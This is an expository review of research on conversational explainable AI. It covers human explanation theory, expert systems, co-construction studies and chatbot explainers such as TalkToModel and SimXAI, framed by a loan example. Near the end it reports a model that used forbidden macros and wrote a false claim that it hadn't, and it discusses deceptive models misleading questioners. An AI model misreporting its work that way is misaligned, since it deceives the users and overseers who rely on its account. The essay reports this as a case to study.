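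Miller also concludes that statistical generalisations are poor explanations unless they come with a cause. When Bea asks why having no loans lowers a score, the bank might reply that earlier applicants without loans defaulted more often. On Miller's account, this would probably not satisfy her, because it doesn't explain why they defaulted.

"Social" means that an explanation transfers knowledge from one party to another and depends on what the explainer thinks the explainee believes. This can happen without words, as when a person asks a question by clicking on part of a picture and the system answers with another picture. The explainee may also dispute the answer. Miller cites research by Antaki and Leudar, who found that most statements in the explanations they studied serve to back up a claim. An explainer therefore has to be ready to defend the reasons it gives.

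An explainer also can't easily tell when an explanation is finished, because people can repeat what they have heard without understanding it. The philosopher Douglas Walton proposed that the explainer test the other person with new questions, and added a rule for stopping on practical grounds so that the two don't keep repeating themselves. Madumal and colleagues have since developed a protocol for explanation dialogues with machines.

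### Programs that recited their rules

Researchers faced the same problem decades before SHAP. MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s that advised doctors on treating infections, reasoned with if-then rules. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, Edward Shortliffe added a command that displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP to help with debugging. The team then realised that showing a doctor the same rule in English would partly justify the program's questions, and devised a way to translate the rules.

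MYCIN was an interpretable model. It reasoned by applying rules, so displaying a rule accurately showed what the program did. But the rules often left out the reasons behind them. William Clancey joined the project in January 1975 and by April had written an essay asking why one rule was so difficult to understand. The rule, which Clancey (1993) recalls as a puzzle in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, was against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to children below about seven. The medical reason is that tetracycline can permanently stain growing teeth. A doctor who knows this can judge when to break the rule, perhaps because an infection threatens a child's life, but someone who has only the rule can't.

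Clancey later built GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's explanations to teach students. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* calls it "completely surprising" how little those explanations could help a student. Clancey found that the written rules left out important knowledge, including the models of disease behind them and the reasons for choosing and ordering their conditions. In the 1970s the researchers had thought of a rule's justification as objective documentation of why the rule was correct. By 1993 Clancey saw it as a rationale that people compose afterwards, which helps others interpret and improve the rule but doesn't prove it right.

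Other researchers focused on what happens after the first answer. Gilbert (1989), in *Explanation and dialogue*, judged that edited traces of a program's reasoning helped developers debug it but had limited value for most users, and described a shift towards dialogue. Moore and Swartout (1989), in *A Reactive Approach to Explanation*, built a system that recorded the goal, plan and assumptions behind each of its explanations. If a user asked an ambiguous follow-up question or misunderstood the answer, the system could consult this record and try something else. *Pointing* suggested letting users point to the part of an explanation they wanted clarified, so the program would not have to work out what a typed question referred to.

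*Generating Interactive Explanations* describes EDGE, Alison Cawsey's system, which planned the content of an explanation separately from the dialogue and let users interrupt. Miller adds that EDGE kept a record of what the user knew and how expert they were, and updated both during the dialogue. He suspects that interaction later received less attention because researchers had to simplify neural networks before they could explain them at all, whereas the older programs already reasoned in steps that people could discuss.

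These systems show that a model can be readable and faithful and still leave people without the explanation they need. They are weaker evidence that dialogue would provide it. Miller describes the evaluation of EDGE as anecdotal, with few people and no formal comparison. The two complaints about expert systems also need different remedies. Follow-up questions help when the program has the relevant information but gave the wrong part of it. MYCIN could not have explained the reason for the tetracycline rule, even in answer to follow-up questions, if nobody had put that reason into the program.

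### What the explainee contributes

Linguists, psychologists and computer scientists have since developed a view called co-construction, in which the explainer and the explainee build an explanation together. Its supporters say that research on explainable AI treats the explainee as someone who passively receives information and then acts on it. They also say that it takes a narrow view of the social process. Many systems adapt to a user's role or expertise at the start, but an explainee's understanding changes during the conversation.

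The third gap is that researchers assess understanding as if there were only one kind. Suppose an algorithm recommends an unusual combination of further training to someone looking for work. The job-seeker may want a justification so they can challenge the recommendation, or want to know what to do next. After learning more about the occupation, the same person may want something different. A single comprehension score could not distinguish these cases.

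Co-construction can be written in symbols. Let Cₜ be what the explainee understands at time t, and Gₜ what the explainer wants them to understand. The explainer can't observe Cₜ and has to estimate it from questions, nods and puzzled looks. If M(Cₜ) is that estimate, then the explainer's next step depends on the difference

Δ(Gₜ, M(Cₜ))

Monitoring means keeping M(Cₜ) up to date, whereas ordinary personalisation estimates the user's understanding once and doesn't update it. Scaffolding means giving the help that reduces the difference. The term comes from research on how adults help with tasks the children couldn't manage alone. The goal can change too, for example when Alex starts by asking how the score works and ends by asking how to raise it. The theory doesn't specify how to compute the difference, so it is more useful for guiding research than for deciding what to build.

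Some evidence suggests that monitoring matters. Clark and Krych found that when pairs of people built Lego models from instructions, pairs who could not monitor each other made eight times as many errors as pairs who could. But the task did not involve explaining a decision.

Fisher (2025), in *Adaptive Explanations*, studied what explainees do in several kinds of explanation. In one study, 64 people explained the board game Quarto to a partner who could speak freely. Fisher divided the game's content into small topics, of which the explainers covered about 49% and the explainees about 21%. Each explainee brought up four new topics on average, mostly by asking factual questions, and explainers took up 83% of these.

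In a second study, three trained explainees listened to 41 explanations and gave only neutral signals of attention. The explainers covered only 37% of the topics. Fisher concludes that an active explainee improves the quality of an explanation, but measures quality by the number of topics covered. The trained explainees already knew the game, so the study couldn't measure what they learned. The explanations lasted two and a half minutes on average, compared with five and a half in the first study, so the explainers covered three-quarters as many topics in less than half the time, which some listeners might prefer.

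*Explain with, rather than explain to* (2024) measured learning in 20 pairs of adults. One adult told the other about unfamiliar objects, and the explainee later judged whether names and pictures matched. Fisher reports that explainees asked 29 questions on average and got 80% of the judgements right, where guessing would give 50%. Those who asked more often what an object was called remembered the names better, but only when the object was in front of them. The other five types of question were not clearly related to recall. With so many comparisons among 20 people, one correlation could be due to chance. Fisher also points out that the explainees knew about the test, which may have prompted them to ask for names.

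Fisher also analysed 11 consultations at a German children's surgery clinic, where doctors explained operations or treatments to young patients and their guardians. These were the most realistic of the explanations, and monologue took up 73% of the time on average. The doctors tended to start the monologues, while the patients and guardians tended to start the dialogues, which came mainly towards the end. This pattern fits a system that gives a short account first and then takes questions, as long as people can also interrupt. It doesn't support replacing a display with a chat from the start.

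### How often researchers consult people

If explanations depend on the person receiving them, researchers need to test them with people. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) tried to count how many papers include such tests. They worked with a librarian to search Scopus, then narrowed the results in stages.

| Stage | Papers left | Share of the first search |
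|---|---|---|
| Title or abstract mentions explainable AI or a similar term | 18,254 | 100% |
| Title or abstract also contains a phrase such as "user test" or "human evaluation" | 253 | 1.39% |
| The paper is on topic | 237 | 1.30% |
| The paper reports a study with people | 128 | 0.70% |

The team read only the 253 papers that passed the second stage. It counted the other 18,001 as having no human study because their titles and abstracts lacked a required phrase: "human", "user" or a similar word just before one of a few others, such as "test", "trial", "feedback" or "interview". "Study" was not among them, so the search would miss an abstract that mentioned only a "user study". It would also miss an abstract that reported results from "200 participants", and any paper that described its experiment only in the main text. The first stage can also include papers that only apply an existing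 method or use explanations for scientific discovery, where a test with lay users may be unnecessary.

The 0.7% figure is therefore better read as a minimum than as an estimate. Suh and colleagues argue that even a tenfold error would bring it only to 7%, but reviews that were checked by hand or automated differently suggest that the error could be larger. Moshkovitz and colleagues found user studies in 11% of papers from three leading conferences. Nauta and colleagues, whom Suh and colleagues cite, reviewed 300 papers and found that one in five evaluated their method with users. These two reviews cover more selective venues, so the share in the whole field may be lower. In all of these reviews, including Suh and colleagues' own, most papers didn't test their explanations on people.

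Suh and colleagues' reading of the 128 studies may be more informative than their count. Thirteen studies didn't report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Many did little more than ask whether participants found the output explainable or compare it with an obviously worse alternative, which doesn't show whether anyone understood the model.

For *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue*, Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues (2022) interviewed 26 practitioners who regularly used explanation methods, for 30 minutes each, about what they wanted from explanations. Fourteen were doctors who also did research, and twelve were policy researchers who studied models for financial decisions such as loan approvals. All had used methods such as LIME and SHAP, but only 11 said they understood how LIME works, and none understood the details of any other method.

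All 26 liked getting some understanding of deep learning models, and 21 liked seeing which features counted for or against a prediction. But 25 disliked being unable to have a conversation with the explanation, 24 disliked being unable to follow up, and 24 disliked not knowing how accurate it was. One called it "extremely frustrating" to get a single explanation and no way to pursue it. The researchers drew five principles from the interviews:

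- The system should understand a continuing series of requests and match each to a suitable explanation method.
- It should respond with informative explanations that fit the context.
- It should give a reliable indication of how confident one can be in an explanation.
- It should reduce the work of getting explanations, including the need to write code.
- It should interpret each request in the light of the earlier conversation.

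All but two participants brought up dialogue themselves when interviewers asked what explanations should offer, so the demand is unlikely to come from a leading question. But they were imagining a system that always understands and answers well, and wanting such a system is not evidence that it would improve their understanding or decisions. Some of their wishes also have little to do with conversation, since a chart could include an estimate of its accuracy and a good menu could remove the need for code. The interviews don't cover people like Alex, who have to live with a decision and have never used SHAP.

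### Timing, tone and repair

Mathur and Desai (2026), in *Explanations as Dialogues*, extend the argument from an explanation's content to its delivery. They argue that timing, tone, pacing, the system's apparent personality, the history of the conversation and repair (clearing up misunderstandings) are all part of the explanation, because they help determine what it conveys. On this view, researchers should study the whole exchange instead of a single output.

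They support this with three scenarios, which draw on earlier research but are not experiments. Margaret, who is 72, asks a health app why it raised a concern. It replies with her fatigue reports, average blood pressure and a medication adherence score of 61%. She reads the reply twice, doesn't understand it, and says nothing to her doctor. Kimi, a student, makes the same type of algebra mistake three times and gets the same correct explanation each time, though her real problem is misreading which term to isolate first.

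Kimi's case supports the argument better than Margaret's. A single message in plainer language might have been enough for Margaret, but students get Kimi's problem wrong for different reasons, so no fixed text could help them all. A tutor has to find out each student's reason, and can do so by asking. However, Mathur and Desai wrote the outcomes themselves, so the scenarios can illustrate the claim but not confirm it.

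In the third scenario, David asks a travel assistant why it recommended a destination, and it replies that he had mentioned a child and a liking for the outdoors. The answer fits the conversation and satisfies him, but those preferences may not have influenced the recommendation, and the assistant may have put the reason together afterwards. Mathur and Desai warn that David can't tell the difference, and that a fluent, personal answer may lead him to trust it too much. The qualities that make an explanation work as conversation can therefore hide that it isn't faithful.

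### From people to machines

Most of this evidence concerns people explaining things to people. Miller offers it as a starting point for machines, arguing that people attribute human traits to artificial agents and will expect the kind of explanations they get from each other. The practitioners in Lakkaraju and colleagues' interviews did imagine questioning a model as they would a colleague, although they can't hold a model responsible for a bad reason, as they usually could a colleague.

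Much of what Miller recommends also doesn't require a conversation. A bank can guess that a refused applicant wants to know why it didn't approve the loan, and tell them in a printed letter that they would have been approved with one loan instead of three. This explanation is contrastive and selective, even though it is fixed. Conversation becomes necessary when the explainer can't predict the question, as with Bea, or can't tell what the person has misunderstood, as with Kimi. How often this happens will differ between loan refusals and hospital consultations.

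Human explanation is also not always a good model to copy. Miller acknowledges that people select causes in biased ways. For systems that aim to create trust, the survey suggests that simplicity, generality and coherence could count at least as much as the likelihood of a cause. A bank that followed this advice could give Alex a simple and agreeable reason that mattered little to the score. An explanation has to be faithful first, as Rudin demands, and the rules of conversation can then guide the choice of which accurate things to say. Miller has since proposed that systems instead present evidence for and against the options a person is considering.

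Grice's maxims also assume that the two parties are cooperating, but a bank and an applicant who wants to contest its decision have partly opposed interests. People take such interests into account. Miller describes an experiment by Dodd and Bradshaw in which participants read an account of a car accident that contained false assumptions. They later remembered these as facts if the account came from a neutral bystander, but not if it came from the driver. Similarly, an applicant might accept the mistakes of the bank's software if they regard it as neutral, or reject its correct statements if they regard it as the bank's representative.

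Machines have some advantages over people as explainers. People feel some social pressure to show that they have understood an explanation, and this pressure may be weaker with a computer. Howley and colleagues found that students asked more questions when they learned with a robot than with a human teacher. Alex might likewise ask a chatbot a fourth question that would be embarrassing to ask a bank clerk.

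In the experiments with David the student, irrelevant facts stopped affecting people's predictions once they believed that nobody had chosen those facts. This suggests that an irrelevant bar may do little harm if Alex knows that the software prints the same bars for everyone. But a chatbot that replies to Alex's own question seems to choose what it mentions, so Alex may read more into an irrelevant detail in its answer than into the same detail on a chart.

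## How a system answers questions about a model

Software that answers questions about a model needs rules for the conversation and a way to compute the answers. Researchers at first worked on these separately. Some studied how explanations proceed between two speakers, while others built tools that explained a prediction on request.

### The moves in an explanation

Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *A Grounded Interaction Protocol for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, wanted a protocol based on real conversations, because earlier ones, including Walton's, were idealised and nobody had checked them against data. They collected 398 explanation dialogues from 20 transcripts. Hearings of the US Supreme Court supplied 145 of these, journalists' interviews 118, conversations between people and chatbots 85, and question sessions on the website Reddit 50. The team labelled each piece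 of text by hand, for example as a why-question, an explanation or a counterargument, and turned the labels into a diagram of states and permitted moves. In outline, it works like this:

- The explainee asks a question, or the explainer volunteers an explanation.
- After a question, the explainer either answers or asks for clarification.
- After an explanation, the explainee can acknowledge it, ask a follow-up question or dispute it.
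- A dispute opens an argument inside the explanation. The other party can concede the point, counter it or explain further.
- The dialogue ends after an explanation, an acknowledgement, or a concession or counterargument. A question on a new topic starts a new one.

The explainee can repeat these loops many times. *Towards a Grounded Dialog Model for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the work, describes a typical path. In terms of the loan, Alex asks about the low score and learns that having three loans lowers it by four points. Alex acknowledges this but objects that two of the loans were settled long ago, and the bank accepts the objection.

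In the transcripts, people often gave background to their questions and argued when talking to other people, but almost never when talking to a chatbot. Madumal and colleagues suspect that people don't expect a chatbot to understand the context. The chatbots were entrants in a 2016 competition and the much older program Eliza, so people may well behave differently with current ones.

The new protocol leaves out Walton's test of understanding and relies on the explainee's acknowledgement, which is weaker evidence because people can say they understand when they don't.

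To test the protocol, the team had 14 people play a computer version of Ticket to Ride, a board game about building railway routes. A program used the opponent's moves and gaze to predict their plans, and players could discuss the predictions in a chat window. In this Wizard of Oz study, a researcher wrote the agent's messages while players believed they were chatting with software. In one exchange, a player rejected a prediction, saying the opponent was heading for El Paso. The agent agreed because the opponent was by then looking at El Paso.

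Of the 101 dialogues, 96 followed the protocol. In the other five, players combined moves that the protocol allows only in sequence, for example by starting an argument before the agent had answered their follow-up question. The high figure is less surprising because the researcher always followed the protocol, so only the players could break it.

The protocol specifies the order of moves but not what a question means or how to answer it. *Tell me more* (Wijekoon, Corsar and colleagues, 2024) partly addresses this by letting users ask for a follow-up explanation that complements, replaces or validates the previous one. Experts decide beforehand which types of explanation can serve each purpose. In the paper's loan example, an applicant who has received a counterfactual asks for validation, and the chatbot responds with the most similar earlier case. The paper's trial offered participants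 only complementary follow-ups, so it didn't test the other two kinds.

### Letting the user adjust a counterfactual

Glass-Box, which Sokol and Flach (2020) describe in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, was an early working system. It answered spoken or typed questions about a decision tree that classified people as good or bad credit risks. Visitors to a conference and a research festival chose one of ten fictional applicants by scanning a printed card, and could then change the applicant's details. They could ask four types of question:

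- "Why?" returned the shortest counterfactual.
- "Why despite …?" returned one that did not change the feature they named.
- "Why given …?" returned one that did change it.
- "What if …?" let them propose a change themselves, starting either from the applicant or from a counterfactual that Glass-Box had just offered.

A distance measure can't capture how hard each change would be for Alex, but Alex could make up for that with these questions. The answer to "Why?" might be one loan instead of three. If Alex can't settle any loans, "Why despite my loans?" gives 20% utilisation. A perfect payment record alone only brings the score to 35, so the answer to "Why given my payments?" must include a second change and might be perfect payments and 60% utilisation. Alex could then ask, "What if I only get to 96%?" The score would be 35 again, so this route leaves little room for late payments.

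Glass-Box found its counterfactuals by comparing the branches of the tree, each of which ends in a prediction. It looked for branches that had the opposite prediction and required the fewest changes. Because the explanations came from the same tree as the predictions, they were always true of the model, but they also revealed parts of it. "Had you been older than 25" reveals a threshold, and someone who asked enough questions could reconstruct the tree. Sokol and Flach suggest limiting the number of questions or replacing numbers with phrases such as "slightly older". A vague answer would be less useful to Alex, who needs to know how much of the card balance to pay off.

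Visitors could also ask, "Is the decision fair?" Sokol and Flach had manually marked certain features as protected, and Glass-Box reported unfair treatment if it found a counterfactual that changed one of them. This check detects a model that uses a protected feature directly, but it would miss one that uses a stand-in, such as a postcode closely associated with ethnicity, unless someone had marked the stand-in too.

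Sokol and Flach collected informal feedback from six experts and 11 festival visitors. Many were satisfied with the explanations and said that the personalised ones gave them the information they wanted. Their most common worry was that they couldn't argue with the system or convince it that a decision was wrong. Glass-Box supported the explanation part of Madumal and colleagues' protocol but not the argument part. It also took a lot of work to adapt, because each new dataset had to be annotated by hand and might need a newly trained language component.

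### Turning a question into a query

*Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) describes a more general system for tabular data. TalkToModel answers a question in three steps.

TalkToModel first uses a language model called T5 to translate the question into a formal query. For example, "What are the three most important features for people older than thirty-five?" becomes `filter age greater than 35 and topk 3`. The query language has 24 operations, which can select cases, change their features, run predictions, compute feature attributions, find counterfactuals and look for patterns in the model's mistakes. TalkToModel then runs the query on the data and the model and inserts the results into prewritten sentences. These sentences contain only what the programmers wrote and what the operations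 returned, so the system can't invent a reason when it words the answer.

To handle follow-up questions, the query language has an operation that retrieves the last selection of cases and another that retrieves the last analysis. After asking about patients over 30, a user can therefore ask "How important is BMI for them?" to refer to the same patients.

The weak point is translating questions into queries. To test this step, Slack and colleagues wrote 50 questions for each of three datasets, had crowd workers rephrase them, and removed bad versions, leaving about 150 to 200 test questions per dataset. The largest T5 model produced exactly the right query for 63.5% of questions about German credit risk, 66.4% about COMPAS and 76.8% about diabetes. It did much worse on questions that combined operations in a way it had not seen in training, getting only seven of 29 right for COMPAS. Exact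 matching is strict, since a differently built query can sometimes give the same answer. But TalkToModel only allows output that follows the rules of the query language, so even a misread question produces a query that runs and returns an answer.

Each new dataset also requires a new translator. TalkToModel adds the dataset's feature names and categories to its query language, fills 687 question templates with them to generate 20,000 to 40,000 pairs of questions and queries, and fine-tunes T5 on these pairs. Because the templates already exist, a bank with a new table of applicants would mostly need computing time. If the bank wanted a new type of operation, someone would have to extend the query language and write new templates.

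TalkToModel also chooses between explanation methods. Unless the user requests a particular one, it computes attributions with SHAP and with four settings of LIME, then tests each by adding random noise to the features that the method ranks highest. If the ranking is right, the prediction should change a lot. The measure for a set of features is

Fudge(f, x, m) = (1/N) Σ |f(x) − f(x + εₙ ⊙ m)|

where m marks the features to disturb, εₙ is the noise and N is 10,000 repetitions. TalkToModel adds up this measure for the top feature, the top two and so on up to half of the features, and uses the method with the highest total.

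In a separate check on the diabetes data, changing the features that the chosen explanations ranked in the top half shifted the prediction by 0.107 on average, compared with 0.083 for SHAP and at most 0.072 for LIME. The check was likely to favour the chosen explanations because it resembles the rule used to select them. Both the check and the rule measure how strongly a prediction reacts to changes near the case, whereas a SHAP value compares the case with an average, so a correct SHAP value can still score badly. Because the system selects explanations automatically, two answers in one conversation may come from methods that define importance differently.

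### One language model and eleven functions

Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SIMXAI*, replaced the translator, the rules for context and the templates with a single language model that can call functions. The functions are ordinary programs that query the model or run an explanation method. SimXAI doesn't need training for a new dataset, because the language model reads a short description of each function and its inputs. It answers a question in a loop:

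1. The language model decides whether the question needs a function. If it doesn't, the language model answers directly.
2. It chooses a function.
3. It fills in the function's arguments from the question and the earlier conversation.
4. If an argument is still missing, it asks the user.
5. The function runs.
6. The language model puts the result into words.

Suppose the bank gives Alex such a system, and Alex asks, "What if I cut utilisation to 30%?" The system runs the what-if function on Alex's record, with utilisation changed from 70% to 30%. The function returns 40 − 3 − 4 + 2 = 35, and the system replies that the bank would still refuse, by two points.

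Alex then asks, "And if I also close one loan?" The question doesn't mention utilisation, so the language model has to carry over the first change from earlier in the conversation. With both changes, the score is 40 − 3 + 3 + 2 = 42, and the bank approves. If the system left out the first change, it would calculate 34 and report a refusal. If Alex had said "instead" rather than "also", 34 would have been the right answer. If Alex had asked only about paying off "some of the card", the system should have asked how much.

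TalkToModel can misinterpret a follow-up question despite its operations for context. Nguyen and colleagues asked it what would happen if a patient's glucose level were 50, and then, "What if it was 105?" It kept glucose at 50, set the body mass index to 105 and predicted diabetes. When SimXAI replaced its conversational parts, it changed glucose to 105 and predicted no diabetes. In a user study, people answered more questions correctly with the SimXAI version.

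Nguyen and colleagues based the functions on the question bank by Liao and colleagues.

| Function | What it returns |
|---|---|
| `get_prediction` | The prediction for a case |
| `get_global_explanation` | How the model behaves overall |
| `get_local_explanation` | Why the model made this prediction |
| `explain_why_not` | Why it did not predict another outcome |
| `explain_how_to_be_that` | Changes that would lead to another outcome |
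| `explain_how_to_still_be_this` | Changes that would keep the outcome the same |
| `explain_what_if` | The prediction after a change the user proposes |
| `get_model_performance` | A measure such as accuracy |
| `get_data_information` | The data used for training and evaluation |
| `get_model_information` | The type of model, its training, strengths and limits |
| `get_output_information` | What the outputs mean |

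SimXAI uses an off-the-shelf language model with 8 billion parameters, small by current standards. It chose the right function for 86% of 462 single questions, 88% of 26 questions in short conversations, and 92.5% and 96% of the questions in two sets of longer conversations. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the earlier conversation helps the model identify what users want. But the longer sets contain only 40 and 31 questions, so one more mistake would lower either score by about three points. GPT-5.1 wrote those conversations, and for half of them its instructions included the list of functions. Real users' questions may fit the functions less well.

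These figures are also not directly comparable with TalkToModel's 63.5% to 76.8%. They measure how often SimXAI chose the right function, while TalkToModel's measure how often it got every detail of the query right. A system that chose the what-if function for Alex's second question but left out utilisation would pass SimXAI's test. A separate test on the longer conversations partly addresses this difference. When a question depended on what came before, SimXAI's answer used the context coherently in 90.9% of cases in one set and 94.7% in the other.

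In the last step of the loop, the language model can add to a result or change it, a risk that templates avoid. Nguyen and colleagues checked this on 71 questions and found that 93.6% of the answers in one set and 91.5% in the other were faithful to what the function returned. A larger model might do better, but they didn't test one.

### Hiding the results from the language model

In another design, a language model interprets the question but does not word the answer. *Explainability Assistant* (Krjutškov, Barbu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with 20 functions, first built for a model that forecasts an office building's electricity use. For each question, the language model has to produce a list of function calls and a sentence saying what it is about to do. The user sees both and can notice if the system has misunderstood. The team moved the system from electricity to heart disease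 by changing only the configuration.

The system produced exactly the right calls for 74% to 94% of test questions, depending on which of four language models it used. Krjutškov and colleagues compare the 94% with 76.8% for TalkToModel, but the 76.8% was the best of TalkToModel's three results and came from a different set of questions. They acknowledge that part of the improvement comes from better language models.

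*Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, 2026) applies the strictest form of this design to heart disease. The language model never receives any results. The hospital's own computer runs the functions and displays the output in templates, so patient records don't reach the company that provides the language model, and the language model can't misreport a figure. But the language model also can't use an odd result to detect that it made the wrong function call, or interpret a follow-up such as "What about the second suggestion?", because it hasn't received the suggestions.

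Barbu and colleagues tested six language models on 343 requests, and the best three handled 86.9% to 89.8% of them correctly. These three differed widely on some of the harder requests:

| Type of request | Cases | Gemma 4 Mixture of Experts | Gemma 4 dense | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on a detail from earlier in the conversation | 38 | 71% | 95% | 95% |
| Conflicts with the earlier conversation | 15 | 87% | 20% | 13% |
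| Leaves out a necessary detail | 34 | 91% | 91% | 82% |
| Asks for something no function provides | 25 | 92% | 72% | 64% |

For the last three types, the right response was to ask or decline rather than call a function. The two models best at carrying details forward were also the most likely to guess when the context was contradictory. Alex's second question requires carrying details forward, but a system that does this well may also fill in something Alex never meant. Only 15 requests were contradictory, but a gap between 87% and 13% is too large to be due to chance.

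When a request didn't specify a patient, GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V4 Flash sometimes guessed patient 0 or 1 and showed the number only in the function call. A doctor who overlooked it would then read a correct explanation of another patient's prediction.

### Three ways for an answer to fail

Someone who gets a wrong or misleading answer from such a system needs to know where the system went wrong, because each type of failure has a different fix.

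**The system misreads the question.** If it leaves out the utilisation change and tells Alex that the bank would refuse, the answer is true of the model but addresses a different question. This happens less often with better language models. The system can also repeat its assumptions in every answer, as in "with 70% utilisation and two loans, the score is 34". TalkToModel's templates do this, so a careful user could have seen that it had set the body mass index to 105. Glass-Box also repeated users' conditions, but this turned some of its answers into long monologues.

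**The system misstates the result.** Suppose the what-if function returns 42, and the chatbot tells Alex that the bank would approve because it cares most about card balances. The result supports the approval but not the reason. Using templates or keeping the result from the language model prevents this. A bank that wants more fluent answers could display the function's output next to the chatbot's sentence so Alex can compare them.

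**The system accurately reports an explanation that is unfaithful to the model.** If LIME gave equal weight to Alex's scores with two, three and four loans, which are 34, 27 and 23, its straight line would fall by 5.5 points per loan. A chatbot could report this number correctly, and Alex might conclude that closing all three loans would add 16.5 points. It would add nothing, because the score with no loans is also 27. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that SimXAI can't detect this kind of error, and their figures of 91.5% and 93.6% measure only whether the answer matches the function's output. The remedy is to test the explanation method against the model, as TalkToModel tries to do, or to use functions that run the model itself. A what-if answer can't fail in this way, because it is the model's own output for the changed case.

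An answer that avoids all three failures can still leave a person with a wrong idea. Xuan and colleagues found that extra explanations from this type of chatbot did not reliably correct participants' earlier misreadings.

### Questions that no function answers

Slack and colleagues report that TalkToModel has a query for 30 of 31 core questions from the question bank. They left out what they call socio-technical questions, such as what results other people have had with the model. Even when a question has a query, the result may not answer it. For "why not" questions, TalkToModel returns a feature attribution for the other outcome. When there are only two outcomes, this is essentially the original attribution with the signs reversed, so Alex learns nothing new from it about the ten missing points.

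None of SimXAI's functions can determine whether a rule is fair. They could show Bea that having no loans lowers her score by four points, and perhaps how the bank collected its data, but not whether the bank should take points from people who have never borrowed. Glass-Box's fairness check comes closest, but someone must first decide which features a fair decision may not use. A chatbot could give the reason the threshold is 37 only if the bank had recorded it.

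A system should say that it can't answer such questions and, if possible, who can. In Barbu and colleagues' tests, Gemma 4 Mixture of Experts consistently declined questions about matters such as treatment or prognosis and pointed to what the system could do instead. The other language models declined only some of the time, and otherwise might run a series of explanations for the patient, as if the doctor had asked about the prediction. Similarly, if Bea asked whether her score was fair, a chatbot might show her how the score was calculated, and she might take this for a justification.

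Objections are also difficult to handle. If Alex says that the bank's record of the loans is out of date, the what-if function can show that the correction would lead to approval, but not whether Alex is right. In Madumal and colleagues' protocol, the explainer can concede a point, but a chatbot's concession is meaningless if it can neither check the records nor change the decision.

Finally, people may ask about the chatbot itself. When Barbu and colleagues asked five participants to describe the model behind the heart disease predictions, one described the chatbot's language model instead of the decision tree. The functions explain only the decision tree. If a doctor asked why the chatbot had interpreted a question as it did, the language model would have to describe its own behaviour, with no function to check the description against.

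## The case for letting language models explain themselves

Nothing checks a chatbot's reports about itself, and this matters more when the language model also makes the decision. Suppose a bank gives Alex's file to a language model and asks whether to approve the loan. Alex can ask the model why it refused and get a fluent answer, but the bank has no formula to compare the answer with.

Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, see an opportunity in such conversations. They propose that a language model should act as a teacher of its own workings, and they call this agentic interpretability. It has three parts:

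- The model takes the initiative. It may clarify something the user didn't ask about, or suggest what to explore next.
- The conversation runs over several turns, so the user can ask again and the model can try another explanation.
- The model keeps a picture of what the user knows and misunderstands, and uses it to decide what to explain. The user, in turn, forms a better picture of the model.

The model's picture of the user can be as simple as a record that they know nothing about gravitational waves, or as elaborate as a graph of everything they have understood so far. Kim and colleagues argue that without such a picture, a system has to guess what each person needs or explain everything at length. Supporters of co-construction make a similar argument about human explainers. But Kim and colleagues also value the user's understanding for its own sake, because they worry that people will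 fall behind as models improve.

The proposal, agentic interpretability, differs from "inspective" methods, which look inside the model. Some of these produce a display, such as a saliency map. Mechanistic interpretability goes further and tries to identify the circuits inside a network that produce a behaviour. For example, a researcher might switch off one connection and measure what changes. This works without the model's cooperation, which agentic interpretability depends on.

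### Chess lessons and open-model surgery

The best-developed example is about chess. In a real study, Schut and colleagues taught grandmasters new concepts from AlphaZero, a program that plays chess better than any human. Kim and colleagues imagine an AlphaZero that can talk. This version finds that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play, so it introduces a concept called "super_chess_37" and sets puzzles slightly harder than the player could solve alone. The player can ask questions throughout.

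Kim and colleagues offer two more hypothetical examples. In one, a model trained on a project's whole history of experiments, code changes and discussions suggests hypotheses that its developers have overlooked. In the other, which they call "open-model surgery", researchers talk to a model while they switch off or amplify parts of it, as neurosurgeons talk to a patient who is awake during brain surgery.

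Existing systems cover parts of this vision. *KnowThyself* (Prasai, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes a chat interface to tools for inspecting language models. A language model rephrases the user's question, a router sends it to a suitable tool, and the system explains the output. This makes inspection easier for people who can't program, but the answers come from the tools, not from the inspected model's account of itself.

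### Objections to a talking model

An uncooperative model could mislead the user. Kim and colleagues accept that their approach may then be the wrong tool, and recommend inspective methods for audits and other safety-critical work. But they argue that most advanced models in mid-2025 did not consistently deceive people in severe or obvious ways, so people should use this period to catch up. They also think a deceptive model would struggle to stay consistent through long questioning, especially while researchers were altering its internals. Nobody has tested this in the form they describe.

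Models can also misreport their own work. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from the training of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in which the model had to complete a task without using macros. It used one anyway and added a line to its script declaring that it hadn't, which would have misled a user who relied on the model's account.

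An explanation given in conversation is also incomplete, because it covers only what comes up. Researchers who look for circuits want an exhaustive account so that they can reliably detect a behaviour such as deception, and Kim and colleagues concede that conversation is an inefficient way to get one. Alex may not mind an incomplete account of a single refusal, but a regulator who wants to know whether the model ever penalises applicants for their ethnicity needs an exhaustive one.

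A third objection is that a conversation leaves nothing for other people to examine. Two experts can look at the same heatmap and argue about it, but each will have a different conversation with the model. Kim and colleagues suggest asking the model to end with a summary, like the minutes of a meeting, that people can check and revise. The summary would help people agree on what the model said, but it would not show whether what the model said was true.

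Finally, the user's replies are part of the method, which Kim and colleagues call "human-entangled-in-the-loop". This makes the method hard to evaluate. If one user asks sharp questions and another asks vague ones, they have in effect used different methods, and a researcher can't easily repeat or compare the results. Kim and colleagues propose testing the user with a simulation task after the conversation. The user guesses some property f of a new case x, such as whether the model considers an answer good, and the researcher compares the guess with the true value f(x). For chess, the researcher could count how often a player recognises the new concept in unfamiliar positions. If nobody can compute f, the researcher can check whether the player's rating improves. Language models could play the user in early tests to save money, but the final tests need people.

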